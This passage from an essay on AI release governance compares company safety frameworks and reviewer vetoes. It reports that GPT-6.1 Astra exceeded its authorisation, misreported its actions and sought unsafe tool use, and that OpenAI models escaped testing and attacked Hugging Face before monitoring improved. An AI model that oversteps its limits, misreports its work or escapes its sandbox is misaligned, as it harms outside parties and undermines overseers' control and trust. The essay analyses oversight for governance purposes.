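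OpenAI binds itself to release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. However, the executives this standard is supposed to restrain also make the final decision on whether the safeguards are sufficient.

As an exception, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. In December 2022, Google could lower its standards in response to ChatGPT without announcing the change.

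The 2025 text would also have helped with GPT-4 Turbo, because it lets the advisory group decide whether a model needs review when that is unclear. Mira Murati could have asked the group instead of comparing what Sam Altman and the general counsel had told her about the lawyers' view.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still applying the existing text in September, when it classified its GPT-6 Astra model in *Path to Astra*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that a model needs a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It is unclear who can refuse to let a model proceed, though the requirement sounds binding. OpenAI added only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the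 advisory group.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists oversight inside and outside the company as a shared feature, but other companies divide the power differently. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 comes closest to a binding review. If a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, Google can make it generally available only after an internal governance body has judged the case for its safety adequate. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 leaves the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, who act on a written recommendation.

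Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Before going ahead, they had to send it, along with internal feedback, to the directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Of the four arrangements, this one gave staff the clearest way to get an objection past the executives, as long as nobody edited the feedback first.

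### Complaints that would not count

Even reviewers with a veto need grounds for using it. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, which it chose because the risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The Bing chatbot's declaration of love to Kevin Roose was unpleasant but fell far short of severe in this sense.

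Bard's advice on scuba diving is a harder case because it could have killed someone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. If a chatbot gave the same fatal advice to 60 divers in different places over a year, the deaths might not meet that test because they would be separate incidents.

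OpenAI's release rules used to cover emotional manipulation more directly. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), the 2023 framework tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address it through its usage rules, research and investigations of misuse. It put its work on emotional well-being and bias under the same heading.

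The 2026 document includes "harmful manipulation", but mainly as influence operations and election interference, so it would still not cover a chatbot that urges one man to leave his wife. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

Such narrow rules are reasonable, because a committee that had to consider every false or biased answer would have less time for weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI also has rules for ordinary behaviour in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values that include honesty, human agency and care, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. But OpenAI conceded that its current models do not fully meet it, and the Model Spec would help reviewers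 stop a launch only if OpenAI let them reject a model that fell short.

OpenAI's rules would have required a review of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. It is less clear whether they would have covered Microsoft's test in India, because they apply to models that OpenAI itself plans to deploy. In either case, the reviewers would have checked whether the model could help with weapons and hacking, and an early GPT-4 would very probably have passed. Bing used the same model. Bard started on a small version of LaMDA, which was even less likely to reach a threshold for catastrophic risk. Bard's reviewers reportedly complained that it made inaccurate and dangerous statements, which would have been outside the scope of such a review.

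### Bard's delay in the European Union

An outside authority did get Google to postpone Bard's launch in the European Union. In May 2023 Google opened the chatbot to more than 180 countries and territories but left out the EU. In June it told the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google's handling of Europeans' data, that it planned to launch there within days. On 13 June Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner, said that Google had not given the regulator a detailed briefing or an impact assessment, which European law requires before a company uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk.

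Bard launched in the EU on 13 July. By then Google had given users more information and more control over their data, and had agreed to report to the Commission after three months.

The Commission could point to a missing document without having to prove that Bard was dangerous. It could also fine Google or order it to stop using Europeans' data. That threat was credible in the spring because Italy's regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy until late April.

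The delay lasted about a month and concerned personal data, which had little to do with the reviewers' main worry that Bard would give false answers, such as wrong instructions for landing a plane. There is no evidence that Bard became more accurate while Google prepared its documents. The episode does show that Google would wait, even while competing with rivals, when someone outside the company could penalise it for going ahead.

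### Whistleblowers and outside assessors

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, would give some help to someone in the position of Bard's reviewers. It protects employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for such reports and share them with their directors at least once a quarter. Quarterly reports may be too slow to affect a launch, since Google opened Bard to the public only six weeks after announcing it.

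Under the act, a danger is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, which again leaves out most complaints about chatbots. But the act also requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so an employee could report a skipped test even if the model seemed harmless. This fits Rosie Campbell's complaint about India. Skipping promised tests would breach OpenAI's framework, but ignoring its advisory group might not, because OpenAI's leaders are allowed to decide without the group.

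In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had whistleblower protection since 2 August 2026. Neither law would have covered the India test. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that. GPT-4 probably exceeds the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, but Microsoft was testing it on people in India.

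On 16 November 2026, OpenAI also signed agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its safety work from inside the company. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people there for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say that it declined.

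In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessing organisations could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to its employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

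Under the same terms at Google in 2023, Bard's reviewers could not have spoken confidentially to an assessor about the changes to their evaluation unless they were on the approved list. The assessor could have published their account only if Google confirmed it or the assessor obtained other proof, such as both versions of the document. Otherwise, the assessor could at most have told the public that Google had declined to confirm something.

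### Two reports from September 2026

In late September 2026, newspapers reported within about a day that OpenAI had cancelled a release after its own safety tests and that its executives had earlier rejected employees' warnings.

| | GPT-6.1 Astra | Monitoring during tests |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | The model exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions | OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models |
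| Source of the concern | The company's own tests | Two employees, in emails to executives |
| OpenAI's response | It cancelled the October release | Executives said testing had to go as fast as possible |
| Who decided | Not reported | Executives whom the article does not name |
| Evidence | Statements by a named safety executive | Emails seen by reporters, and unnamed employees |

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, summarising a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing demanding work without help, but did worse on tests of whether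 it behaved as people intended and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. The Reporter.gr article calls such a cancellation rare. OpenAI announced the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models.

A company can therefore refuse to release a finished model because it misleads users, without waiting for evidence of a catastrophe. But the decision reveals little about the authority of OpenAI's safety staff, because no report identifies an executive who wanted to release the model. Google's refusals to release LaMDA leave the same doubt. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". The commercial cost of choosing safety may have been fairly low here, since OpenAI already had GPT-6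 Astra on the market and had publicly called for slower development in the weeks before the cancellation.

The other report was a New York Times investigation, also published by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Two employees had emailed executives months earlier to warn that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives rejected the warning, replying that the tests had to move quickly so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said it took such concerns seriously but recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

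There is unusually good evidence that heeding this warning could have helped. OpenAI later replayed the recorded attack with its new monitoring system switched on. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was an easier test than a live attack, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the system. But in September the system also caught a new escape within 15 minutes. It is not known whether the two employees had asked for similar monitoring. The new system adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, by Constantin's account.

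A veto over releases would not have helped these employees, because the attack happened during testing. The reviews that OpenAI now requires before each stage come earlier, but a model can still escape during a stage. The employees were predicting a failure, whereas Jain could point to test results that fell short of a standard. Executives may find a measured fault harder to dismiss than a forecast. OpenAI may also have become more cautious after the attack, which came between the warning and the cancellation.

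### The case against a veto

One objection to a veto is that reviewers do not bear the losses from delay. Suppose a product offers 10 units of benefit and has a 5 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 5, less than the benefit, so the product is worth releasing. A reviewer whom colleagues judge only by the harm would still have reason to block it. An executive whom investors judge only by the benefit might release it even if the chance of harm were 20 percent, which would make the expected harm 20. A veto gives the final decision to the reviewer instead of the executive, but neither has to weigh both the harm and the benefit.

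Experts also disagree about the risks, as they did over GPT-4 and Bard, so someone has to choose whose judgement is binding. At OpenAI the executives make that choice, and they could appoint people who were unlikely to use a veto. Reviewers might also become less candid if a blunt warning could cancel a colleague's product.

A veto can also blur responsibility, because a chief executive who needs the reviewers' approval can point to it if something goes wrong instead of taking all the blame. Microsoft's spokesman did much the same when he mentioned the DSB's later approval of the India test.

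A veto also gives product teams a stronger reason to avoid review. They could call a launch an experiment or a small test and argue that the rule does not apply. Gennai argued this way about Bard, even though her reviewers' advice was not binding.

### Limited vetoes and other remedies

These objections are much stronger against an unlimited veto than a narrow one. A company could let reviewers block a product only if it failed tests set in advance. It could also require reviewers to state what would satisfy them, and let the block lapse after a month unless the directors renewed it. Executives would then know how long they might have to wait, and reviewers could not hold a product back indefinitely because they disliked it. Such a veto could have blocked Bard only if the tests had covered false and harmful answers.

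The worry about responsibility also depends on responsibility being clear without a veto. It was unclear at Google, since no one has publicly named the senior leaders who approved Bard.

Companies could improve on this without giving reviewers a veto by requiring any executive who overrules a recommendation to explain why in writing before the launch. OpenAI already records its advisory group's reasoning. Under its 2026 framework, it also records why it considers a risk acceptable and when that justification might no longer hold. Neither document expressly requires its leaders to answer advice they reject. If Microsoft had had to answer OpenAI's reported warning about unhinged replies, someone might have suggested a limit on conversation length before the launch. An executive could still write an empty explanation and go ahead, so the rule would work best if someone with power over the executive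 read it.

For that reason, a company could automatically send every rejected objection to its board. The directors would need the reviewers' own document, because sending them only the group's final report would not have helped with Bard. Part-time directors could not study every disagreement, but they would have to read only the cases where reviewers had advised against a release and executives wanted to proceed.

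Neither remedy would have worked in India, where there was no review to answer or pass on. A technical control would have been more useful there. Microsoft and OpenAI could have set up their servers to block public access to an unreleased model until the DSB had recorded its opinion. Altman's "second key" of 2015 was a similar idea, except that his board would have had to agree to a release. Under the weaker server control, Microsoft's executives could still have overruled the DSB, but the company's engineers could not have started the test before the DSB had considered it.
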